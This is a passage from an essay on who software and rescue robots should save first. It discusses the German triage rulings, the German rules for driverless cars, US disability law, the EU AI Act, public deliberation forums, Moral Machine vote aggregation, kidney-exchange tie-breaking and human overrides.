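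British military medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, which also covered patients' likely quality and length of life as well as merit and affiliation, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. Participants decided whether they would delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Concealing this prevents prejudice against machines from distorting the answers, but it does not show how many participants would have delegated if they had known. Dstl had not published results when it described the trials in March 2026.

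These results show that medics like to delegate to software that decides as they would, but not that such matched software saves more lives. Matching can also copy a medic's bad habits. One of the attributes in both countries' trials is favouring patients from one's own unit or a similar military background. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so software that faithfully copied a medic with a strong preference for comrades would copy a violation. A designer could prevent this by forbidding the software to use a patient's unit, whatever the medic's score on that attribute.

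## What does the law allow?

Like the Geneva Convention, laws in Germany, the United States and the European Union limit what triage software may consider. Germany also regulates whom a driverless car may endanger. These rules mostly forbid certain reasons for choosing whom to save. Hardly any specify whom a rescuer must save, so doctors and designers decide the rest.

### Germany's short-lived triage law

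When COVID-19 arrived, Germany had no statute on how hospitals should allocate scarce intensive care. Doctors relied on recommendations from DIVI, an association of intensive-care and emergency specialists, which ranked patients by their likelihood of surviving the acute illness and treated frailty and other serious illnesses as signs of poor prospects. A group of people with disabilities feared that their impairments would count against them in a shortage, and complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the legislature had failed to protect them.

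The Federal Constitutional Court agreed. Its order of 16 December 2021, published in English as *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), required the legislature to act as soon as possible. But the court held that hospitals may rank patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness, because this involves no judgment about what a life is worth.

If hospitals ranked patients by long-term survival instead, people whose disabilities shorten their lives would regularly get lower priority, and doctors might also wrongly assume that a disabled patient had few years left. The court thought the aim would then be "maximising human lifespans as such" rather than the patient's survival. Counting expected life-years fits that description, so a German hospital that ranked patients this way would have a weak legal defence.

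The court also worried about frailty scales. Many disabled people need help with daily tasks, and a scale may record this need as frailty even if it is unrelated to their chance of surviving pneumonia.

The order left the legislature free to choose a remedy, such as setting criteria, requiring several people to make each decision, or improving training. The Federal Constitutional Court held that human dignity "prohibits any weighing of life against life", but this does not prevent a law on who gets scarce treatment.

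Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany*, a summary by its law library, sets out the main provisions:

- Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival.
- They had to disregard disability, age and frailty.
- They could not take intensive care away from one patient to give it to another.
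- Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

If Spooner and Sarah had needed the same ventilator, Spooner would have received it under these rules. Sarah's age could not have helped her even if their odds had been equal. Software could have estimated the odds, but the two doctors would still have had to examine both patients and make the decision.

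The ban on considering age leaves unclear whether doctors could still use it to predict survival. A rule that lets them consider only short-term survival seems to call for the best available estimate, which for COVID-19 patients included age. A new law should specify which uses of age it forbids.

Section 5c also applied only to shortages caused at least partly by a communicable disease, so it did not cover a hospital overwhelmed by a train crash.

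### What the court decided in 2025, and what it left open

Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the section, arguing that it violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their occupation. The court rejected the first argument because the doctors had described their work only in general terms, without describing specific treatment decisions. It accepted the second in an order dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November, holding that occupational freedom includes a doctor's freedom to choose treatment and that only a valid law could restrict this.

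Section 5c was invalid because the federal parliament had no power to enact it. Germany's constitution leaves a subject to the 16 states unless it assigns that subject to the federation. The federation can legislate against communicable diseases, but *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)* explains that the court considered section 5c to deal with the consequences of a pandemic and do nothing to fight one. Two of the eight justices dissented.

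The official notice in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares the whole section incompatible with occupational freedom and void. The decision is retroactive, so legally the section never took effect. The law firm Heuking (2025), in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act*, notes that the section therefore no longer binds doctors who allocate treatment in a disaster.

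The ruling is only a limited victory for doctors who want to move ventilators between patients, because the court did not decide whether banning the practice was constitutional in substance. It also did not decide whether a law may exclude age as a criterion or require a second doctor. A state could enact the same rules, and the court might uphold them or strike them down. The 2021 order still stands, so Germany must protect disabled patients, but it has no triage statute that does so.

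Disability commissioners from the federal and state governments asked the states to close this gap quickly and with identical rules, because a person's survival must not depend on where they live (Landesbeauftragter für Inklusion der Menschen mit Behinderungen, *Positionspapier der Beauftragten des Bundes und der Länder*, 2025). When Wahlen asked Berlin's government about its plans, the government replied that the states had the power to legislate and that all 16 should have the same rules (*Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, 2025).

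In June 2026, seven months after the court published its decision, the state health ministers resolved, with no votes against, that a law was necessary to prevent discrimination and give doctors legal certainty. But the states were now less sure that they could pass it themselves, so the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz (2026) decided to commission a legal opinion on whether they could or whether a federal law was needed. The lawyers are also to propose wording for the law.

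The Deutscher Behindertenrat, the council of German disability organizations, wants the new law to go further than the old one. Under its proposal, doctors would ask only whether each patient has a real chance of surviving intensive care. If several do, doctors could not compare their odds. Spooner and Sarah would probably both qualify, and the council proposes no method for choosing between them. The proposal resembles the philosophical view that patients above a threshold have a claim to an equal chance. The 2021 order does not require such a rule, because the court accepted survival prospects as a criterion for allocation.

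### Taking treatment away

Suppose a man has been on a ventilator for a week and now has a 10% chance of survival with it. A woman arrives who would have a 60% chance with it. Each will die without the machine. Moving it to her would save, on average, 50 more lives in every 100 such cases. Section 5c forbade the move. Emanuel and colleagues recommended it in 2020, and New York's guidelines allow it after a scheduled reassessment.

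The main argument for moving the ventilator is that the man got it only because he happened to fall ill first. If both had arrived at the same moment, the woman would have received it under section 5c. A ban may also make doctors more reluctant to start treatment. A doctor who could stop later might give a patient with unclear prospects a three-day trial on the ventilator, but under a ban might keep it free for someone with better odds.

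Opponents can answer that a patient already in treatment would lose more than a place in a queue. He and his family have relied on the hospital to continue treating him, and he could lose his ventilator to any new arrival with better odds of survival. If each newcomer had a 20% chance of having better odds, he would have about an 11% chance of keeping the ventilator through ten arrivals. People who expected this might stay away from hospital until it was too late. Survival scores are also often wrong, so each extra comparison would increase the risk that he dies because of an error.

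Lawyers commonly hold that, under German criminal law, a doctor who can treat only one of two new patients commits no wrong by failing to treat the other, because nobody can fulfil both duties. Stopping one patient's treatment to save another is harder to justify, because it breaks a duty not to harm the first. The German Ethics Council took this view in its March 2020 recommendations. It thought that ending a treatment that was still medically appropriate in order to save someone else was not objectively lawful, though a doctor who did so in good conscience could hope for leniency.

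Foot would disagree about the ethics, because she regards turning off a ventilator as letting someone die. The hospital provides the machine, and when the machine stops, the disease kills the patient. I find this convincing for a hospital's own ventilator but not for one that a patient brought from home, because turning that off looks much more like taking away something that belongs to him.

But even if withdrawal is a form of letting die, the arguments about reliance and repeated comparisons remain. They are strongest when the reason for moving a ventilator is that a newcomer's odds are slightly better. They are much weaker when the patient has clearly got worse since treatment began, and they have no force when treatment can no longer help. In that last case doctors may stop treatment anyway, and the Deutscher Behindertenrat would ban withdrawal only while treatment still makes medical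 sense. New York's approach is a reasonable compromise because reassessing patients at fixed times limits how often they risk losing the ventilator.

A rescue robot could face the same problem if it pulled Sarah from her car and, while swimming to the bank, detected Spooner still alive in his. Her chance of survival would probably be well above 11% by then, so even a robot that only maximized expected survival would usually keep hold of her. But if it kept recalculating and her pulse weakened, it might let her go to save Spooner. A designer who thinks that would be wrong has to add a separate rule against it.

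### Cars that may count people but not compare them

The ban on weighing life against life comes from the court's 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act, which overturned a power to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court cited that judgment in its triage order. Germany's rules for self-driving cars have to fit the same principle.

Under Rule 9 of the German ethics commission's 2017 report, a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who create traffic risks may not sacrifice uninvolved people.

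The second and third parts seem to conflict, since a car that hits one person instead of three has apparently offset one against three. The commission answered that when the car is programmed, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that reduces casualties can lower everyone's risk, as in Barnett's argument about the six islanders. The commission admitted that its members had not fully agreed on what should happen once particular people are in danger. Its answer also leaves a difficulty, because the program written in advance later steers the car towards somebody.

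The commission could only make recommendations, but parliament set a binding rule in 2021 when it added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The section covers vehicles that operate without a human driver in approved areas. Such a vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weight them by personal characteristics.

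The two rules overlap on age but differ on numbers and bystanders:

| Choice after the brakes fail | Rule 9 (2017) | Road Traffic Act (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| One adult or one child | Age may not count | Age may not count |
| One pedestrian or three, all in the road | General programming to injure fewer may be justifiable | No express rule on numbers, but a general duty to reduce harm |
| One child or two people aged 80 | Numbers may count, age may not | Numbers are not a personal characteristic; age may not count |
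| Three people in the road or one uninvolved person on the pavement | The car may not sacrifice the uninvolved person | No express protection for the uninvolved person |

In the third row, a car programmed to reduce casualties would hit the child. Many visitors to the Moral Machine would object, but German law does not let a manufacturer satisfy them. In the last row, the Act's wording does not seem to forbid the car from swerving onto the pavement, but the constitutional ban on weighing lives still could, so a manufacturer would be unwise to assume that the swerve is legal.

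German law also treats survival odds differently on the road and in hospital. A doctor may compare two patients' chances of survival, which depend largely on their physical condition. Rule 9 forbids a car to use physical constitution, so it could not choose to hit the sturdier of two pedestrians on the grounds that he would be more likely to survive. Foot's distinction between aiding people and injuring them explains the difference well.

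### Disability law in the United States

American states and hospitals write their own crisis standards of care, but federal disability law limits what those standards can contain. The main statute is section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bars programmes that receive federal money from discriminating against qualified people because of a disability. It covers nearly all hospitals, since they receive payments from public health insurance.

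The federal health department, HHS, used this law during the pandemic to make states change their plans. In April 2020 Alabama dropped a plan under which people with severe intellectual disabilities could be considered poor candidates for ventilators. That August Utah agreed to stop considering survival beyond the short term, which is close to what the German court required the following year. It also agreed that hospitals would not take away ventilators that patients brought with them.

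Utah's agreement also dealt with a flaw in organ-failure scores. The part of SOFA that measures brain function adds points if a patient can't speak intelligibly, even if the patient never could. Someone who is fully alert but can't speak because of cerebral palsy would get two points for brain failure. If the patient's other organs scored 6, the total would be 8, and under New York's rules the patient would fall from the red band to the yellow one and might lose the ventilator. Hospitals have to make reasonable modifications in such cases, such as ignoring points that reflect a lifelong disability rather than the present illness.

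HHS wrote more detailed protections into a rule that took effect in July 2024. Under the rule, a hospital may not deny or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, a judgment that the patient will be a burden on others, or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. It may still refuse treatment that current medical knowledge or the best objective evidence shows is inappropriate for the patient. These provisions don't forbid comparing individual patients' odds of survival, so they would allow a hospital to choose Spooner over Sarah.

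The rule also restricts how hospitals may count years of life. Suppose two patients would each live ten more years, but a formula counts each of the disabled patient's years as 0.6 because of her disability. She would score 6 and the other patient 10. A hospital may not use such a formula to deny her an equal opportunity for treatment. Counting her ten years in full would avoid this ban, though a disabled patient whose condition shortened her life could still object on other grounds.

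Texas and 16 other states sued over the rule in September 2024, objecting mainly to what it says about gender dysphoria and to its requirements for care in the community. In December 2025 HHS proposed to revise the passage on gender dysphoria. It did not propose changing the provisions on medical treatment, which were still in force at the end of 2025. Even if HHS repealed them, section 504 itself would still apply, but hospitals would have less guidance about what it requires.

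Another 2024 rule, under the Affordable Care Act, applies more directly to software. It gave hospitals until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule doesn't ban such inputs. A hospital could keep age in a survival model if including age made the predictions more accurate, but the hospital would have to consider whom this might harm.

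### The EU's rules for emergency software

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates how developers build and test triage software but sets no rule on whom the software should put first. Point 5(d) of Annex III lists as high-risk AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, set priorities for dispatching them, or triage emergency patients.

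A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a minor task, such as putting records into a standard format. This exception does not apply if the system profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating a person's health from their data. Software that ranks patients would therefore normally be high-risk.

The developer must then manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable and representative data, examine the data for bias, keep technical records and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The developer must state in these records what the system is designed to optimize and how much its different parameters matter. This requirement is useful for triage because reporting a high AUC would not be enough. A company would have to record whether its software put the sickest patients first or the ones most likely to survive, and regulators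 could ask to see that record.

Hospitals and ambulance services must also assign trained people to oversee the system, and those people must be able to override it. The Act requires developers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Before first using the system, a public hospital must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights, including which groups it could harm. These rules do not guarantee careful oversight when a dispatcher has forty calls waiting and only a few seconds for each.

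These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that moved the date for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Triage software that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device has until 2 August 2028. Until those dates, the Act's high-risk duties do not bind a hospital that buys such software, but data-protection, medical-device and discrimination law do.

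The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover software that ranked wounded soldiers for a medic. It is less clear whether the Act would treat the robot in the river as a triage system. The robot does not answer emergency calls or dispatch ambulances, and point 5(d) refers to triage of patients in emergency healthcare. Comparing two drowning people's odds of survival is much like triage, but the robot's makers could argue that neither person was a patient yet.

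## Who should decide?

Even if a law forbids a robot to consider age or disability, someone must still decide how much survival odds, the number of people who could be saved, and luck should matter. Parliaments, doctors, manufacturers, the people in danger and the wider public each have some claim to make that decision.

### Parliament or the doctors

When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the federal triage rules in 2025, doctors' representatives were pleased. Edgar Pinkowski, president of the medical chamber in the state of Hesse, wrote in *Besser spät als nie* (Hessisches Ärzteblatt, 2025) that no law can regulate triage, because each decision requires a careful judgment of the individual case. Bremen's medical chamber, which had since 2022 opposed the ban on moving treatment from one patient to another, welcomed the ruling in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen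 Stellenwert* (2025), but its president regretted that the court had not dealt with the content of the rules.

Doctors can notice things that lawmakers did not anticipate. A patient with terrible blood results may have a problem that a surgeon can fix in ten minutes, and a rule based on the results would not account for that.

Disabled people have reason to worry about what else might influence a doctor. The Deutscher Behindertenrat and Germany's federal and state disability commissioners want binding rules. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the commissioners argued that the constitution's ban on disadvantaging disabled people limits doctors' professional freedom. They also want disabled people to help write the rules.

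Medical expertise covers only part of the choice. A doctor may be able to estimate that Sarah has an 11% chance of survival, but medical training doesn't teach how much her youth should count. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, make a similar point about patients with small children. Leaving doctors to choose alone also risks human error and a lifelong emotional toll, according to *Public Opinion on Priorities Toward Fair Allocation of Ventilators During COVID-19 Pandemic*.

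Parliaments are slow, and Germany still hasn't replaced the rules it lost. Majorities have also endorsed discriminatory norms, as *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out, though a constitution can limit that danger. A law can forbid certain reasons for choosing between patients and leave doctors to judge the odds of survival in each case, as the German rules did. Pinkowski's objection is strongest against a law that tries to do more.

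The objection is also weaker when software ranks the patients. A program follows a general rule whether or not parliament writes it, so without a law, a developer may write it instead. If triage can't follow general rules, hospitals should not let software rank patients.

### The people who build the machine

Freedman and colleagues argue that AI researchers should be closely involved in setting an algorithm's priorities, because they can work out how those priorities will affect decisions in practice. A legislator might not realize, for example, that sorting survival odds into two bands rather than four would send the robot to Sarah instead of Spooner.

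But a developer who understands what a weight does may not know what it should be, and may also have an interest in the answer. Carmakers, for example, sell to the people who ride in their cars, so they may favor passengers over pedestrians. A sensible compromise is for developers to test several rules and publish who would gain and lose under each, and for someone else to choose. No law or vote covers every situation, so developers will still have to fill some gaps, but they can record how they did so.

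### Should the person in danger choose?

The philosopher Jason Millar thinks some of these choices belong to the person whose life is at stake. In *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child's life?* (2014), he imagines a driverless car approaching a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in the road. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the person inside.

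Millar compares deciding what the car does in the tunnel to an end-of-life decision in medicine. Doctors let cancer patients decide whether to have chemotherapy, because the decision is deeply personal and no answer is right for everyone. If engineers decide what the car does, they take a similar decision away from the person in it, which Millar calls "paternalism by design".

The comparison leaves out the child. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only her own life, but a driver who sets the car to go straight ahead also decides that the child will die. A narrower version of Millar's proposal would avoid this problem by letting the owner set the car to hit the wall, but not to hit someone it would otherwise spare. The manufacturer or the law would still have to decide what the car does when the owner hasn't chosen the wall.

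The argument applies even less well to rescue. The car has one occupant, who can choose a setting before the trip, but the robot in the river belonged to neither Spooner nor Sarah. Both of their lives were at stake, so both would be entitled to choose. If each asked to be saved, the robot would need another rule to decide between them.

Part of Millar's argument still holds, because a rescuer can respect a person's wish to give up their own place, as Spooner wanted to do.

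### Half a day in Maryland

Anyone might need rescue, so the public also has a claim to decide. According to *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), people accept decisions more readily when the process seems fair, even if they dislike the result. The US National Academies say that citizens may lack the expertise to assess a SOFA score but are well able to deliberate about questions of value, such as whether doctors may withdraw a ventilator.

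Researchers tried this in Maryland between 2012 and 2014, before the state had a plan for sharing ventilators in a severe flu pandemic. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) describes the 15 half-day forums they held with 324 people. Eight were for the general public and seven were for health and disaster workers, who met separately so that their expertise would not sway the public.

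Participants received background reading in advance, then discussed six principles in small groups with a trained facilitator. They could put questions to a panel of experts, whom the organizers had told to stick to facts and keep their own values out of it. The researchers surveyed everyone before and after. These are the answers after discussion:

| Give priority to | Should count often or always | Should count rarely or never | Should come first |
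|---|---|---|---|
| Those most likely to survive the illness | 71% | 8% | 31% |
| Those likely to live longest afterwards | 56% | 16% | 38% |
| Those who are valuable to others in a pandemic | 48% | 21% | 17% |
| Those who have lived through fewer stages of life | 30% | 28% | 3% |
| Those who came first | 21% | 48% | 10% |
| Winners of a lottery | 4% | 82% | 1% |

Participants did not want any single principle to decide everything. Still, the results favour Spooner more than Sarah, since chance of survival was a popular principle and hardly anyone put youth first. The second row may include some support for the young, because young people usually have longer to live.

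Participants were more divided over taking a ventilator from one patient who needs it to save another. After discussion, 63% said this was sometimes right, including 79% of the health and disaster workers and 58% of the public. About half of the people whose answers the researchers could compare changed their minds during the day, which is a good reason to let people talk before asking them to vote.

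The averages also hide a disagreement between Black and white participants in the forums. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds that a Black participant wanted expected life-years to count often or always were about a third of a white participant's. Black participants were also more likely to favour first come, first served. These figures are uncertain because the sample was small and consisted of volunteers who could spare half a day, and nearly two-thirds of the lay participants had a college degree.

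In 2018 some of the same researchers repeated the exercise in Central Texas. *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2020) reports the same concern with fairness, but the Texans talked much more about obligations to family. Thirty participants can't represent a region, but the difference suggests planners should not assume Maryland's answers hold everywhere.

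Schoch-Spana and colleagues also list objections to consulting the public at all. Voters have already elected representatives, the subject may cause distress and confusion, and people may feel cheated if officials can't show how their views affected the policy. Publishing the reasons for accepting or rejecting each view would partly address the last problem. *Too Many Patients* (Biddison, Faden and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by the Maryland researchers, proposes a framework that combines a basic scoring system with adjustments for particular considerations. This fits the participants' reluctance to rely on one principle.

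### Letting voters steer a car

A forum can produce principles, but a machine needs exact instructions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that derives them from the Moral Machine survey in four steps:

1. Visitors to the website compare pairs of crash outcomes. The system used about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people.
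2. For each visitor, a program estimates how much weight they give to each of 23 features, such as the number of girls in a group or whether pedestrians are crossing legally.
3. The program averages the visitors' weights to produce a single set.
4. When a crash is unavoidable, the car uses these weights to score each possible outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

The program does the averaging in advance because a car with a split second to act can't consult a million models.

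Averaging people's weights can lead to a different choice than a majority vote. Suppose three voters must choose between saving one child and saving two adults, and all of them give each adult a weight of 1. Two voters also give the child a weight of 1, but the third gives the child a weight of 5. A majority would save the adults, but averaging would save the child, because the child's average weight of 2.33 is more than the adults' total of 2.

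Such reversals seem to be rare. In tests with two possible outcomes, the averaged weights gave the same answer as a simulated vote 98.2% of the time. These tests measured only how well the averaged weights reproduce the vote, not whether the voters were right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects, much as Harris did, that using the survey as a benchmark treats popular opinion as moral fact. Noothigattu and colleagues could reply that people who disagree about moral facts still need some way to decide. They would also use the vote only when legal rules did not settle the matter.

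The Moral Machine left out survival odds. Without them, the system would have only the information that one person in the river was a man and the other a girl.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues gave the public's answers a smaller role in their work on kidney exchanges, which help patients whose willing donors have incompatible kidneys. Two such patients can swap donors, and longer chains of swaps are also possible. A computer looks for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several combinations may tie for the most.

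To break these ties, the researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about patients a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age, health-related behaviour and general health got the most support. Another 289 people then chose between eight patient profiles that varied by age, drinking and health. Dickerson and colleagues later gave the same profiles to language models.

The researchers turned the answers into scores. If two patients have scores *a* and *b*, the model predicts that a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of people would choose the first. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, so the model predicts that about 81% would choose the first. The algorithm maximizes the number of transplants before it uses these scores, so favoring higher-scoring patients never reduces that number.

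In simulations, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But when the algorithm used them, it matched the most popular kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular, a 70-year-old former heavy drinker with cancer in remission. Almost all the effect was on patients whose blood types made them hard to match. A tie-breaker can therefore strongly affect who gets matched when ties are common.

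The researchers were right to use the scores only to break ties because the scores, like the Moral Machine's percentages, show how many people prefer to save someone, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 81% of people would save a child rather than an adult with the same odds. The formula would give the child a score about 4.3 times the adult's. If a robot multiplied the scores by survival odds, it would go to Sarah, by 0.47 to 0.45, even if nobody thought a child mattered 4.3 times as much as an adult.

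### Can the public's answers be trusted?

Averaging people's answers can treat minorities badly even when everyone answers honestly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed the averaging method with a simplified population of two groups, each with members who all agree with one another. By their formula, a minority of 30% gets its preferred outcome in about 26% of disputes if the groups disagree in half of all possible cases, and in about 13% if they disagree in five-sixths of cases.

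Averaging can give a minority more influence than a direct vote, in which it would lose every one of these disputes. But the majority can exaggerate its views to pull the average back towards what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome.

Hospitals competing for organs have more reason to exaggerate than visitors to a website about imaginary crashes. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that people with a stake in transplant policy may not report their real ethical priorities. One remedy is to pick a voter at random for each decision and follow that person's view. Nobody then gains by lying, and a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average. But the machine will sometimes follow a view that almost everyone else finds appalling.

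Prejudice is a problem in discussions too. One participant in Maryland said that prisoners should not get priority. In Seattle, a group that critics nicknamed the "God committee" considered patients' social and personal features when choosing who would get scarce dialysis. *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* describes its judgments as biased. Such prejudice is a good reason to ask the public about general rules instead of individual patients, and to exclude some facts before anyone votes.

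People also change their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found a similar range of 6% to 20% among 404 people.

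Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out across a large population, and it should if people waver at random. But Keswani and colleagues found that some participants considered fewer factors as the sessions went on, and averaging won't remove a change that many people share. It is also unclear which of a person's answers a machine should follow. The later one deserves more weight if they changed their mind after hearing a good argument, but the earlier one does if they had grown tired.

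Unrepresentative samples are easier to fix, at least in principle. Freedman and colleagues recruited people through an online work platform and do not recommend using their scores on real patients. Organizers could invite a random sample of the public to a paid assembly. In-person assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but that is a modest price for a rule that may govern thousands of rescues.

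### One rule in a thousand robots

A bad rule in a robot's software affects everyone any copy of the robot might save, while a human rescuer's bad choice affects the people at one accident.

Suppose 1,000 human rescuers each face a choice like the one in the river, and each has a 5% chance of mixing up who has the better odds. About 50 will make the mistake, and about 17 lives will be lost as a result. Now suppose 1,000 robots share a program that has a 5% chance of containing the same fault. The average loss is still 17 lives, but the actual loss will be either zero or about 340. But a mistake that happens every time is easier to spot than 50 scattered ones, and a single update can correct it in every robot.

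Giving every robot the same rule also removes variety in who gets saved first, a problem Chandak and colleagues warn about in medical advice from language models. Someone with poor odds of survival may occasionally meet a human rescuer who tosses a coin or puts children first, but robots that all favor the person with better odds would pass them over every time. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) found that both weighted scores and strict orders of priority can produce large differences between groups when resources are scarce.

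Surveys that ask about one case at a time can't show whether people would accept this. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) point out that some values, such as equal treatment, concern a rule as a whole. Someone might choose Spooner in any single crash and still object to a policy that never saves someone like Sarah. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people about such priorities directly. They also found in simulations that letting people say they are undecided can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn their views.

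If designers let each region choose its own settings, robots in Texas might give more weight to family than robots in Maryland do. A person's survival would then depend on where the accident happened, which Germany's disability commissioners want to avoid. Regional settings are easier to defend for details than for the basic question of whose life comes first.

### What can a human override do?

Freedman and colleagues give speed as one reason to leave a moral decision to a computer. Doctors usually have hours to allocate a ventilator, and only occasionally minutes, so a person can check a program's advice and reject it. At the river there were only seconds, so an operator watching through a camera could not have recalculated the odds and would probably have had to trust the robot or guess.

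An operator with five seconds can still tell the robot something it has missed, such as that a diver has already reached Spooner. Beyond that, overrides save lives only if the human is right more often than the machine when they disagree, assuming similar stakes each time. Organizations that use rescue robots should test this in exercises. Otherwise, the operator may take the blame for decisions nobody could have improved in the time available.

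People can do more before the emergency. During it, an incident commander can switch the robots from prioritizing the most urgent casualties to prioritizing those whose odds of survival would improve most with help, if reinforcements don't come. That decision takes judgment about the whole scene, but the commander doesn't have to repeat it for each casualty.

The people in the water may also give the robot orders. A robot that obeyed every shout of "save me" would favour whoever was loudest, and a father who shouted for his son would be asking it to save the boy before a stranger, who might then drown.
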